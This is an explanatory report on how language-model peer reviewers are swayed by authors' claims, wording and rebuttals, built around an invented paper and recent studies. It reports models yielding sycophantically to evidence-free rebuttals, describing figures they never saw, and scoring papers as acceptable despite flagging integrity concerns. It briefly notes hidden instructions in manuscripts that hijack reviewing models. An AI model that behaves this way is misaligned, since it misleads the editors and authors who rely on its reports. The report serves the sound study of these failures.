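# How Authors' Claims, Wording and Rebuttals Sway Language-Model Reviewers

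## How language models review papers and where authors can influence them

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers read a manuscript, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In computer science, much of this happens at large annual conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. These conferences have grown very fast. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 6,538 submissions to ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 for 2026. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the committee handling them had over 28,000 members, nearly three times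 as many as the year before.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Given a paper and instructions, an LLM will write a fluent review with scores, and in this report an LLM used this way is called an *LLM reviewer*. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) obtained 900 reviews for about $300, one from each of three models for each of 300 papers.

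### One paper, from submission to decision

Many experiments on LLM reviewers take their papers and review form from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. They do so because ICLR publishes its reviews, the authors' replies and the final decisions, even for papers it rejects, as Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*.

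In an invented submission, the authors propose HalfLabel, a way of training image classifiers. They claim in the abstract that it matches ordinary training while using half as many labelled pictures "for any kind of image". They tested it on two collections of everyday photographs.

An LLM reviewer receives the paper's text and a prompt with instructions for reviewing it. Some systems give the model the PDF itself and others a plain-text conversion; the AAAI system used both. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told the model to act as an ICLR 2026 reviewer and gave it, almost word for word, the guidance that ICLR gives its human reviewers. That guidance centres on four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims with correct and rigorous results, and how much the work matters to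 the community. The prompt therefore explicitly instructs the model to check claims against evidence, though the model may not do so.

Next the model fills in the form: a summary of what the authors claim to contribute, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, an overall score and a confidence rating. The *overall score* is the rating that counts most towards acceptance. ICLR's form also has ratings from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. For HalfLabel, the model might praise the simplicity of the method, object that two collections of everyday photographs cannot support a claim about every kind of image, note a missing comparison with a rival method, and give an overall score of 4 out of 10 with a confidence rating of 4 out of 5. A confidence rating of 5 is for a reviewer who checked the mathematics and other details carefully, but a model can give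 a 5 even if it hasn't done this.

Three to five reviewers assess each ICLR paper. Once the reviews are out, the authors reply to them in *rebuttals*, and each reviewer may then change their score. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during this period and asks reviewers to stay open to raising or lowering their scores. An LLM reviewer keeps no memory of its first reading unless someone supplies it, so the second round usually starts with a new prompt that contains the paper, the first review and the rebuttal. For example, the model might raise its score from 4 to 6 after HalfLabel's authors answer the objection about photographs.

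An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then writes the *meta-review*, a summary judgment of the reviews and the rebuttal with a recommendation. At ICLR, senior area chairs discuss and decide borderline papers and take the hardest ones to the program chairs, who run the conference. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model systems that draft meta-reviews. Some of these systems sort the reviewers' arguments for and against a paper so that an editor can see where the reviewers disagree.

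ICLR 2026 did not follow this sequence. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing site and released the names of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. According to the *Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026), the organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and asked new area chairs to judge where the discussion would have led. The final scores for that year therefore exclude any changes that resulted from the authors' replies.

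### The ICLR scale and the borderline

ICLR changed the numbers on its rating scale for 2026 but kept the wording of the labels. Experiments on older papers use the older numbers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reproduces the older scale's labels in full.

| Meaning of the overall score | ICLR 2024 and 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 1 | 0 |
| Reject, not good enough | 3 | 2 |
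| Marginally below the acceptance threshold | 5 | 4 |
| Marginally above the acceptance threshold | 6 | 6 |
| Accept, good paper | 8 | 8 |
| Strong accept, should be highlighted | 10 | 10 |

Neither scale has a neutral midpoint, so an undecided reviewer must still score the paper above or below the threshold. Crossing the threshold takes one point on the older scale and two on the newer. An average shift of half a point therefore matters more in a study of ICLR 2025 papers than in one of ICLR 2026 papers, at least near the threshold.

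A paper is *borderline* when its average score is close to the cutoff the conference will set for acceptance. Suppose four reviewers, one of them an LLM, gave HalfLabel 4, 4, 6 and 6, an average of 5.0. If the LLM reviewer raises its score by one step, from 4 to 6, the average rises to 5.5. In the sample of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, the median of the human reviewers' average scores was 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.33 for papers accepted as posters and 6.5 for those accepted as talks. The LLM reviewer's change therefore moves HalfLabel from below the median for accepted posters to above it.

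HalfLabel's position is common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simple model in which ICLR 2026 accepts the papers with the highest average scores, up to its actual acceptance rate of 29%. Under that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one level. Real area chairs do more than rank papers by average score, so the figure describes how tightly scores cluster around the threshold and cannot predict any particular decision.

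The same average score can also lead to different decisions in different research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and finds that a paper's topic helps predict acceptance even when its score and year are known. Among 2026 papers with scores around 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was about 6 percentage points.

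An LLM reviewer's score is most informative when compared with other scores from the same model. In the comparison by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave papers that ICLR rejected a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same as the human reviewers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave medians of 6 and 8, so its median for rejected papers equaled the other two models' median for accepted ones. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10.

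### Where LLM reviewers are at work in late 2026

The largest official use is at AAAI. All 22,977 papers that entered full review for AAAI-26, in the autumn of 2025, received one clearly marked AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review included no score or recommendation, and authors whose papers passed the first phase could reply to it. When Biswas and colleagues surveyed committee members, 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. AAAI has kept the arrangement for AAAI-27. In the first phase, each paper receives two reviews and one AI-generated review, which AAAI describes as "non-decisional". Authors can respond between October 19 and 25, 2026.

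Agents4Science, a conference held online on October 22, 2025, went much further by using AI systems as the main authors as well as the reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that three LLM reviewers scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, as their rubric. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48. (On ICLR's 2026 scale, a 4 falls just below the threshold.) Scores varied by model here too, with averages from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on identical instructions. Agents4Science had no rebuttal stage, to keep things simple, so neither conference has had a model score a paper, read the authors' reply and score it again. The evidence on that full sequence comes mostly from experiments.

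Research agents, programs that carry out projects and write them up with little human help, use AI reviewers for feedback on their own drafts. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system, ARIS. Its developers report that repeated review and revision overnight raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5. The workflow also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so some of the gain may well reflect real improvement in the paper.

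Some human reviewers also consult a chatbot, and conference rules on this differ and keep changing. ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish prose but not to judge the paper. In March 2026, ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reported that 506 people who had agreed to the ban used an LLM anyway, in 795 reviews, and that the organisers rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The true number of violations was probably higher, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey admitted to using an LLM. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help, but reviewers must disclose it and submit the initial assessment they wrote themselves.

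Other venues are still experimenting. Kim and colleagues, who consulted policy pages in August 2026, report that NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review with or without an LLM. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer that assesses soundness. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after the reply period has closed. The venues they surveyed still expect human reviewers to form their own judgment and take responsibility for it.

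### What an LLM reviewer has to go on

An LLM reviewer usually works from the document alone. It does not rerun the authors' code, so it cannot check whether HalfLabel reaches the accuracy in the results table. Nor does it see the raw data, so it cannot notice that the authors left out the failed training runs. It can write questions into the review form, but it cannot press the authors in person. The authors, who want the paper accepted, answer later in writing.

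Some systems can use tools when they review a paper. Two of the five main stages in the AAAI-26 system had a Python interpreter for testing mathematics and short pieces of code, and another could search the web for related literature. These tools are enough to catch a faulty formula or overlooked earlier work, but not to repeat weeks of experiments. Participants in the AAAI pilot also complained that the system misread equations and tables.

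Human reviewers face many of the same limits. ICLR does not require them to read the supplementary material, let alone run anything. But a human expert may have tried the rival method, or may know from experience that one of the image datasets is full of errors. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez turned off search and browsing for their models, partly to keep them from looking up whether the papers had been accepted. Those models had only the submission and what they had retained from training.

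### What authors claim, how they word it and what they reply

Almost everything the LLM reviewer sees about a paper, then, the authors wrote. They can influence the outcome at three points.

Authors choose what to claim. *Overclaiming* means stating a result as stronger, broader or newer than the paper's evidence supports. HalfLabel does this when it reports results on two sets of photographs but claims they hold for "any kind of image". A careful reader can catch this by comparing the claim with the experiments in the paper. Other claims can't be checked this way, such as a statement that the authors tuned the rival methods as thoroughly as their own. The reviewer can then ask for the details or *take the claim at face value*, that is, count it as established without checking it against the evidence in the paper.

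Authors also choose how to word their claims. "HalfLabel may reduce the need for labels in some settings" and "HalfLabel removes the labelling bottleneck" can introduce the same tables. Researchers test the effect of such choices with a *content-preserving rewrite*, a new version of a paper that changes the wording or emphasis but is meant to keep the methods and results the same. The abstract is especially important because it is the first account of the results that a reviewer sees, and the one authors had most reason to polish. ICLR tells authors for 2027 that abstracts must reflect the full paper, since human reviewers use them to choose what to review. An LLM reviewer doesn't choose its papers, but the abstract can still lead to *anchoring*, which means letting an early impression weigh more than the later evidence warrants.

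Authors also choose how to reply to a review. HalfLabel's authors might reply with new results on X-rays and satellite pictures, or they might write that the reviewer has misunderstood the paper, that the method is general by design, and that the concern is therefore unfounded. The second reply is an *evidence-free rebuttal*, which confidently contradicts the reviewer but offers no new data, argument or pointer to the paper. Wang and colleagues report that LLM reviewers yield to such replies. Either reply could lead the reviewer to change a 4 to a 6, and the score alone would not show which one the authors had sent.

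## When a changed verdict is justified and when it is a mistake

When an LLM reviewer raises HalfLabel's score from 4 to 6 after the authors reply, the change is *warranted* if new evidence or a corrected misreading justifies the higher score, and *unwarranted* otherwise. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges such changes by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Suppose someone shows next year that HalfLabel works on X-rays after all. A reviewer who raised the score because the authors insisted that the method was "general by design" still made a mistake, because authors could say the same about a method that fails on X-rays.

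### Two conditions for a good reviewer

A good reviewer changes a score when the evidence changes, but not when only the presentation does. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) test LLM reviewers for both behaviors in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*. Their *invariance test* checks whether scores stay the same after an irrelevant edit, and their *directional test* checks whether scores move in the expected direction after a meaningful one.

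Applying these conditions requires knowing what counts as evidence. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes an empirical paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the finding that the authors present as their contribution. A paper is sound only if every link holds. HalfLabel's results may well support the conclusion that it matches ordinary training on everyday photographs, but that conclusion doesn't support a finding about "any kind of image". Dycke and Gurevych treat soundness and convincingness as independent, so authors can make a paper more convincing without repairing its weak link.

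Neither condition is much use without the other. A program that gives every paper a 4 meets the first, since rewording never changes its score, but fails the second because no experiment changes it either. Similarly, a reviewer who ignores every rebuttal can't be misled by an empty one, but will also miss one that reports good results on X-rays.

Shapira and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in recent models, though with multiple-choice questions rather than papers. They added to each prompt a suggestion that contradicted the model's initial answer. In half the questions, the initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. When the suggestion came from the user, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When it came from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of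 the time and Opus 5 27%. A low rate of giving in therefore doesn't prove good judgment, and one also has to count the correct suggestions that the model refused.

Dycke and Gurevych tested both conditions on the same 133 accepted papers. They used language models to make two sets of altered copies. In one set, the edits broke a step in the paper's reasoning, such as by turning a correlation into a causal claim or shrinking a result without changing the conclusion. In the other, the edits switched between American and British spelling, introduced small language errors or rearranged the layout. None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless edits in their scores, share of positive remarks or number of comments on soundness. The test could detect a difference, because a simulated reviewer that mentioned the flaw and lowered its score passed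 on all three measures. The models behind the real reviewers, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The first condition has to hold for each paper as well as on average. An author whose score drops from 6 to 4 because of British spelling has a fair complaint, even if another author's score rises by the same amount. In this experiment, the harmless edits shifted most reviewers' scores by close to zero on average, but individual scores varied widely around that average. The content of the reviews also changed. By an approximate automatic count, between 27% and 57% of the distinct remarks in a pair of reviews appeared in both, depending on the reviewer.

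Some tolerance is unavoidable, because a model can score the same paper differently on two runs. Li and colleagues allowed one point either way on a ten-point overall score. But one point can move a borderline paper across the acceptance threshold on the older ICLR scale, so that tolerance is too wide for such papers.

### How far a claim or a table should move a reviewer

How much a piece of text should move a reviewer depends on how much more often it appears in papers whose claim is true than in papers whose claim is false. Bayes' rule turns this into a number. For a claim S and a piece of evidence E:

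P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

P(S), the *prior*, is the probability that the claim is true before the reviewer takes E into account. P(S | E) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose HalfLabel claims that its gain comes from a new rule for choosing which pictures to label, and that claims like this hold up in 30% of similar papers, so the prior is 0.3. Of 100 such papers, 30 are sound, meaning that their claim holds up, and 70 are not. Suppose authors assert the claim equally often in both groups, say 90% of the time.

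An *ablation table* reports what happens when the authors remove one component of a method, here the selection rule. Suppose such a table appears in 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, perhaps because authors tend to leave out ablations that went badly.

| What the reviewer finds | Sound papers (of 30) | Unsound papers (of 70) | Probability that the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
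| The authors assert the claim | 27 | 63 | 27/90 = 0.30 |
| The paper has an ablation table | 24 | 14 | 24/38 ≈ 0.63 |
| The paper has no ablation table | 6 | 56 | 6/62 ≈ 0.10 |

The assertion doesn't change the probability, but the ablation table roughly doubles it. A reviewer who would raise the score because a paper has such a table should also be ready to lower it if the table is missing.

These percentages are invented, and no reviewer knows the real ones. Shapira and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change and do not assume that models follow it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the problem by using a model's own estimates. The researchers prompt the model for the probability of an outcome before and after some evidence, and for how likely that evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They then check whether its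 final probability follows from its other answers.

This check doesn't require a correct answer, so it is useful for judgments such as a paper's importance, where nobody has one at the time of review. But it tests only consistency, so a model that assigns almost no probability to authors making false claims could accept every assertion and still pass.

### Three mistakes

In the example above, *taking a claim at face value* amounts to assuming that an unsound paper would not make it. Suppose HalfLabel says that the rival methods were tuned as thoroughly as its own, but gives no details. A review that lists "fair comparison with well-tuned rivals" as a strength takes the claim at face value, while one that notes "the authors report equal tuning but give no settings" does not.

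In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final probability. So if a model consistently gives HalfLabel a 6 when the abstract comes before the tables and a 4 when the tables come first, the order has influenced at least one of those scores.

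Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, used this idea to test 108 human researchers for anchoring. All of them reviewed the same invented paper. One group saw the main result in an animated figure that showed a large improvement. The other group first scored the paper with the figure frozen on a frame that showed almost no improvement. The experimenters then blamed a technical fault, showed these reviewers the working animation and let them revise their scores. Without anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the group that saw the animation from the start. The researchers found no significant evidence of anchoring, although the frozen figure had clearly lowered the initial scores for evaluation. Blaming a technical fault mattered because reviewers may choose to mark authors down for a mistake even after the authors fix it.

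*Sycophancy* means moving towards what the other party wants to hear without being given a good reason. Suppose HalfLabel's authors reply only that they are disappointed with the review and would like the model to reconsider, and the model raises its score from 4 to 6. The reply conveys only what the authors want and contains no claim about the paper that the model could have taken at face value.

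Researchers disagree about how far sycophancy depends on who is speaking. Atwell and colleagues point out that a stated opinion can itself be evidence, so they compare how a model responds to an opinion from the user and to the same opinion from a third party. They count only the extra shift toward the user's opinion as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues argue that the fault is giving an assertion more weight than its evidence justifies, which models also do with assertions from sources other than the user. By the first measure, an LLM reviewer that gave in equally to anyone would not be sycophantic. But it would still have made an unwarranted change, which is what matters for HalfLabel's score.

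After a rebuttal, anchoring can make a reviewer change its score too little, while sycophancy can make it change the score too much. Instructions hidden in a manuscript are a separate problem because they are meant to control the reviewing model, not persuade it about the paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that such instructions strongly influenced every system it tested.

### Hard cases

Suppose a reviewer complains that HalfLabel never compares its method with a rival, and the authors reply that the comparison is in the appendix. The authors have run no new experiments, but the reviewer can check the appendix. If the comparison is there and shows what the authors say, the score should rise to what it would have been if the reviewer had read the appendix properly the first time. A model that raises its score without checking is right only by luck, because it would also have raised the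 score if the comparison didn't exist.

The model's explanation of its new score may not show whether the change was justified, since it can write "the authors have clarified this point" either way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, warn against mistaking the form of analysis for real analysis. They had a language model rate the reasoning in reviews without showing it the papers. AI reviews from a public showcase averaged 3.50 out of 5 and human reviews 2.86, but length and venue explained about three quarters of the gap.

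Sometimes the authors run a weaker experiment than the reviewer requested. Suppose the reviewer asked for results on X-rays, where success would raise the probability of the broad claim from 0.3 to 0.63, as the ablation table did for the earlier claim. The authors instead test a third collection of everyday photographs. If HalfLabel would pass this easier test in 90% of cases where the broad claim is true and 70% of cases where it is false, passing raises the probability only to about 0.36.

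When a rebuttal answers only part of an objection, the authors deserve some credit, but raising the score from 4 to 6 is too much. ICLR's 2026 scale has no score between the two, so the reviewer can keep the 4 and explain which part of the objection remains. It helps if the first review named the result that would change the score. Chen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, treat the ability to name such a result as part of a reviewer's competence.

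A promise to run the X-ray experiment later is weaker still. Authors can make it whether or not the method would succeed, so it barely changes the probability that the method would. Promises about code and data carry a similar risk. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) note in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that these may later prove incomplete or unavailable. A promise to replace "any kind of image" with "everyday photographs" is different, because the existing results already support the narrower claim. The reviewer can ask to see the new wording in a revised paper before raising the score.

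Clear writing can also help a paper legitimately. If the authors rewrite a muddled methods section and the reviewer can now see that the experiment was fair, a higher soundness rating is warranted. Clarity is also a merit in itself, so better prose may raise the presentation rating, and perhaps the overall score a little, but it should not raise the soundness rating of a paper that the reviewer already understood.

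LLM reviewers have also made the opposite mistake, lowering their presentation ratings when the problem was soundness. When Li, Li and colleagues removed key technical details from accepted papers, GPT-4o's presentation ratings fell significantly but its soundness ratings did not.

Cautious wording is harder to judge. Suppose two of HalfLabel's training runs failed, and the authors left them out of the paper but, because of them, wrote that the method "may reduce the need for labels in some settings". That phrase truthfully signals their doubt, and the reviewer has no other sign of the failed runs. Changing it to "removes the labelling bottleneck" would remove that signal, even though every number in the paper would stay the same. A lower score for the cautious version is therefore not obviously a mistake.

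But caution also narrows the claim, which makes it easier to support. A careful reviewer might rate the cautious version lower for contribution and higher for soundness. It would be a mistake, though, to lower the soundness rating because the authors state limits that their tables already show.

### Does wording carry information?

The case of the cautious authors suggests a general objection to the first condition: some sensitivity to wording may be rational. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) that stronger papers often have more polished and confident presentation. If so, wording is evidence of a paper's quality. For example, if confident wording appears in 60% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, then by Bayes' rule it should raise a reviewer's probability that a paper is sound from 0.3 to about 0.39.

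Confident wording helps a reviewer judge a paper only while it correlates with the paper's quality. It stops helping if unsound papers are worded as confidently as the rest, and asking a language model for a bolder draft is much easier than producing a convincing ablation table. Wording also helps less once the reviewer has read the results. Authors are often confident because their results are good, so a reviewer who has already counted the results shouldn't count them again because of the tone.

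The objection limits what experiments with content-preserving rewrites can prove. The experimenter chooses the new wording, so it carries no information about the paper's quality. If the score still rises, wording affects the reviewer's score. But rewarding such wording could still work tolerably well on papers whose authors chose their own words. Whether it is a mistake in practice depends on figures like the 60% and 40% above, and the 40% would probably soon change if a conference announced that its reviewer rewarded confident prose.

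## Accepting claims that the paper does not support

An LLM reviewer can accept HalfLabel's claim about "any kind of image" in two ways. It may miss that the authors tested only everyday photographs, or it may list this gap as a weakness and still give the paper a 6. In the second case, an area chair who reads the review learns of the gap, but one who looks only at the scores does not. Researchers test for missed flaws by planting errors and counting how many the reviews mention. To find flaws that a review mentions but the score doesn't reflect, they have to compare the criticism with the score.

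### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined both reviewers' criticism and their scores. They had GPT-5 invent data for experiments that never took place, make tables and figures from the data, and write complete papers around the results. Five groups of papers each used one kind of deception: exaggerated improvements, one-sided comparisons, a show of statistical rigour, polished presentation or a proof with a hidden gap. A sixth group combined all five.

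Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, each reviewed every paper and gave it an overall score on a ten-point scale, and the researchers averaged the three scores. To decide which averages counted as acceptance, they first ran the same models on 200 genuine ICLR 2025 submissions. A cutoff of 7 came closest to reproducing ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%. They also used a looser cutoff of 6.67. They estimated that a genuine paper scoring above it had at least an even chance of being accepted by ICLR.

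Among fabricated papers with exaggerated improvements, 67% passed the stricter cutoff and 82% passed the looser one. The rates were 52% and 69% for papers that combined all five deceptions. Papers with one-sided comparisons had the lowest rates, at 32% and 49%, but even these passed the stricter cutoff about as often as genuine ICLR submissions.

No human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. It also mixes two problems, invented results and gaps in proofs. If invented numbers agree with one another and with the conclusions, the evidence in the paper does support its claims, and a reviewer who has only the document may be unable to tell that the experiments never happened. High scores for such papers show how much LLM reviewers depend on authors' honesty. A careful reader could find a gap in a proof from the text alone, yet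 the papers with such proofs still passed at rates of 35% and 54%.

Some reviews raised a concern about a paper's integrity but still gave it an acceptance-level score. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify the reviews that raised such concerns. Depending on the group, o3 raised them for 26% to 51% of papers, and the other two models for no more than 9%. Of the papers o3 flagged, it still gave 26% to 52% an acceptance-level score. For o4-mini this share reached 100% in three of the six groups, but that figure is based on only a handful of reviews.

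Not every such case is a mistake. A reviewer can reasonably remark that some error bars look suspiciously neat and still recommend acceptance, but not if it believes the authors made up the results. GPT-5's label was either yes or no, so it doesn't separate mild doubts from serious ones.

The researchers then mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 genuine ICLR submissions and told the models to include a fabrication check, with quoted evidence, in their reviews. The share of papers that drew at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, and the share that passed the stricter acceptance cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. The acceptance rates cover both kinds of paper, so some of the increase may have come from genuine ones, but the instruction didn't make the panel stricter overall.

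In another version, the models only checked for fabrication and wrote no review. The table gives the share of papers that each model flagged.

| Model | Fabricated papers, check within a review | Genuine papers, check within a review | Fabricated papers, check only | Genuine papers, check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 8.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
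| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

o3's 81.6% looks impressive until one considers how rare fabrication probably is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are fabricated. At the rates for a check within a review, o3 would flag about 41 of them, along with about 427 of the 950 genuine papers. Only about 9% of the flagged papers would be fabricated, and a conference that rejected them all would turn away ten honest papers for each fake.

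All three reviewing models date from spring 2025 and are now several generations old, so these rates describe the systems of that time. Newer tests have used both newer models and flaws that a reader can find in the text.

### Errors that a careful reader could find

A paper that contradicts itself is a fairer test of whether a reviewer checks claims against evidence, because everything the reviewer needs is in the document. *Beyond Imitation* introduced a set of such papers, the Contradiction Benchmark, in October 2026. The researchers took 257 published papers from five AI conferences and used a language model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on one another. They then made copies and changed one passage in each to conflict with the rest of the paper. This gave 1,164 contradictions, in everything from main claims to details several steps removed from them.

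The researchers' own review system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the next best system. A contradiction counted as caught if any one of four reviews mentioned it. The system generally missed a larger share of the contradictions that were further from the main claims and therefore less important.

Some of the new system's advantage came from its underlying model. The older systems ran on OpenAI's GPT models, and when the researchers switched one of them to Claude Sonnet 4, it improved considerably but still did much worse than the new system. A low score on this test can therefore reflect the model, how the system reads the paper, or both.

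Planted contradictions may also be easier to find than real mistakes. Human raters examined 50 of them and judged that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. The researchers therefore tried papers that authors had withdrawn after discovering an error. For 26% of these papers, their system raised a problem similar to the authors' stated reason for withdrawing them, and for 16% it matched the reason exactly. The other systems reached at most 18% and 9%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were built for machine learning, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match with confidence. Even so, the drop is too large to treat a detection rate for planted errors as a rate for real ones.

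LLM reviewers have caught contradictions in real submissions too. At Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all noticed that one paper's abstract didn't match its content. One of them pointed out that the paper contained conflicting claims about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes. In another submission, a reviewer noticed that R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table. These reviewers had evidently compared different parts of each paper rather than just accepting the abstract.

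However, Bianchi and colleagues chose these cases as examples and did not count how many contradictions the reviewers missed. In an example in the other direction, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished their experiments or reported only the positive results. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude.

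In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide the counts that these examples lack, and for newer models. They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended. Half the preprints were in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in what the paper said about a cited source, and one "general issue". The general issues ranged from typos to methods that didn't match the results and abstracts that contradicted the body of the paper.

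The researchers gave each model either one sentence asking for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows how many of the planted errors the models found in the machine-learning papers.

| Model | All errors, one-sentence prompt | All errors, detailed prompt | General issues, one-sentence prompt | General issues, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
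| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% | 28.9% | 57.8% |

With the short prompt, the choice of model made a difference of about 50 percentage points in both astrophysics and machine learning. The prompt mattered almost as much for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many errors in the machine-learning papers with detailed instructions as it did when asked simply for a report, so it could detect many of the flaws it had missed. The statement that "LLM reviewers miss errors" is therefore no longer very informative without the model and the prompt.

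A small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews did far worse, catching 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers. Training on reviews is evidently not enough to teach a small model to find mistakes.

The stronger models didn't get their results by objecting to everything, as o3 nearly did in the fabrication check. The researchers also collected reviews of the unaltered papers and checked whether the problems raised in them were real. For the leading systems as a group, only 3% of the general issues were false alarms, but complaints about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

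Claims about other people's work were the hardest to check. Suppose HalfLabel cites an earlier paper as showing that a rival method needs twice as many labels, when that paper found no such thing. With the one-sentence prompt, no model caught more than 29% of these errors in either field. In astrophysics, even a version of Claude that could download papers and was told to verify citations never opened a cited paper. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each caught 58% in machine learning. The same instructions helped far less in astrophysics, and the researchers think this is because the models already knew much of the machine-learning literature.

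Zubeldia and colleagues used only 15 papers in each field and relied on language models for nearly all judgments of whether a review had identified an error. They also left out questions without a clear answer, such as whether a paper has enough experiments. HalfLabel's overclaim raises that kind of question. Its abstract claims more than its tables can support but does not contradict them, so a model that reliably catches contradictions could still miss the overclaim.

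*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. The models failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When they did receive the figures, their scores rose slightly and they detected fewer errors. A model that describes a plot it has not seen has presumably taken the plot's content from the authors' text, so its description is not an independent check.

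### What authors admit about their own work

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM reviews agreed with the limitations authors had stated in their papers 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. The models it tested are now old, but the finding is an early sign that LLM reviewers adopt the authors' own account of a paper, including what they say about its faults.

Repeating a true limitation is not in itself a mistake. Authors usually have little to gain from inventing one, so an admission deserves more trust than a boast. Human reviewers may also leave out limitations that the authors have already acknowledged, which would understate the human figure. But authors choose what to admit. If HalfLabel reports that training takes a few hours longer than usual, and the review repeats this but leaves out the missing X-rays, the review will look critical without testing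 the main claim. A list of weaknesses is therefore better evidence that the reviewer checked the claims if it includes some that the authors didn't mention.

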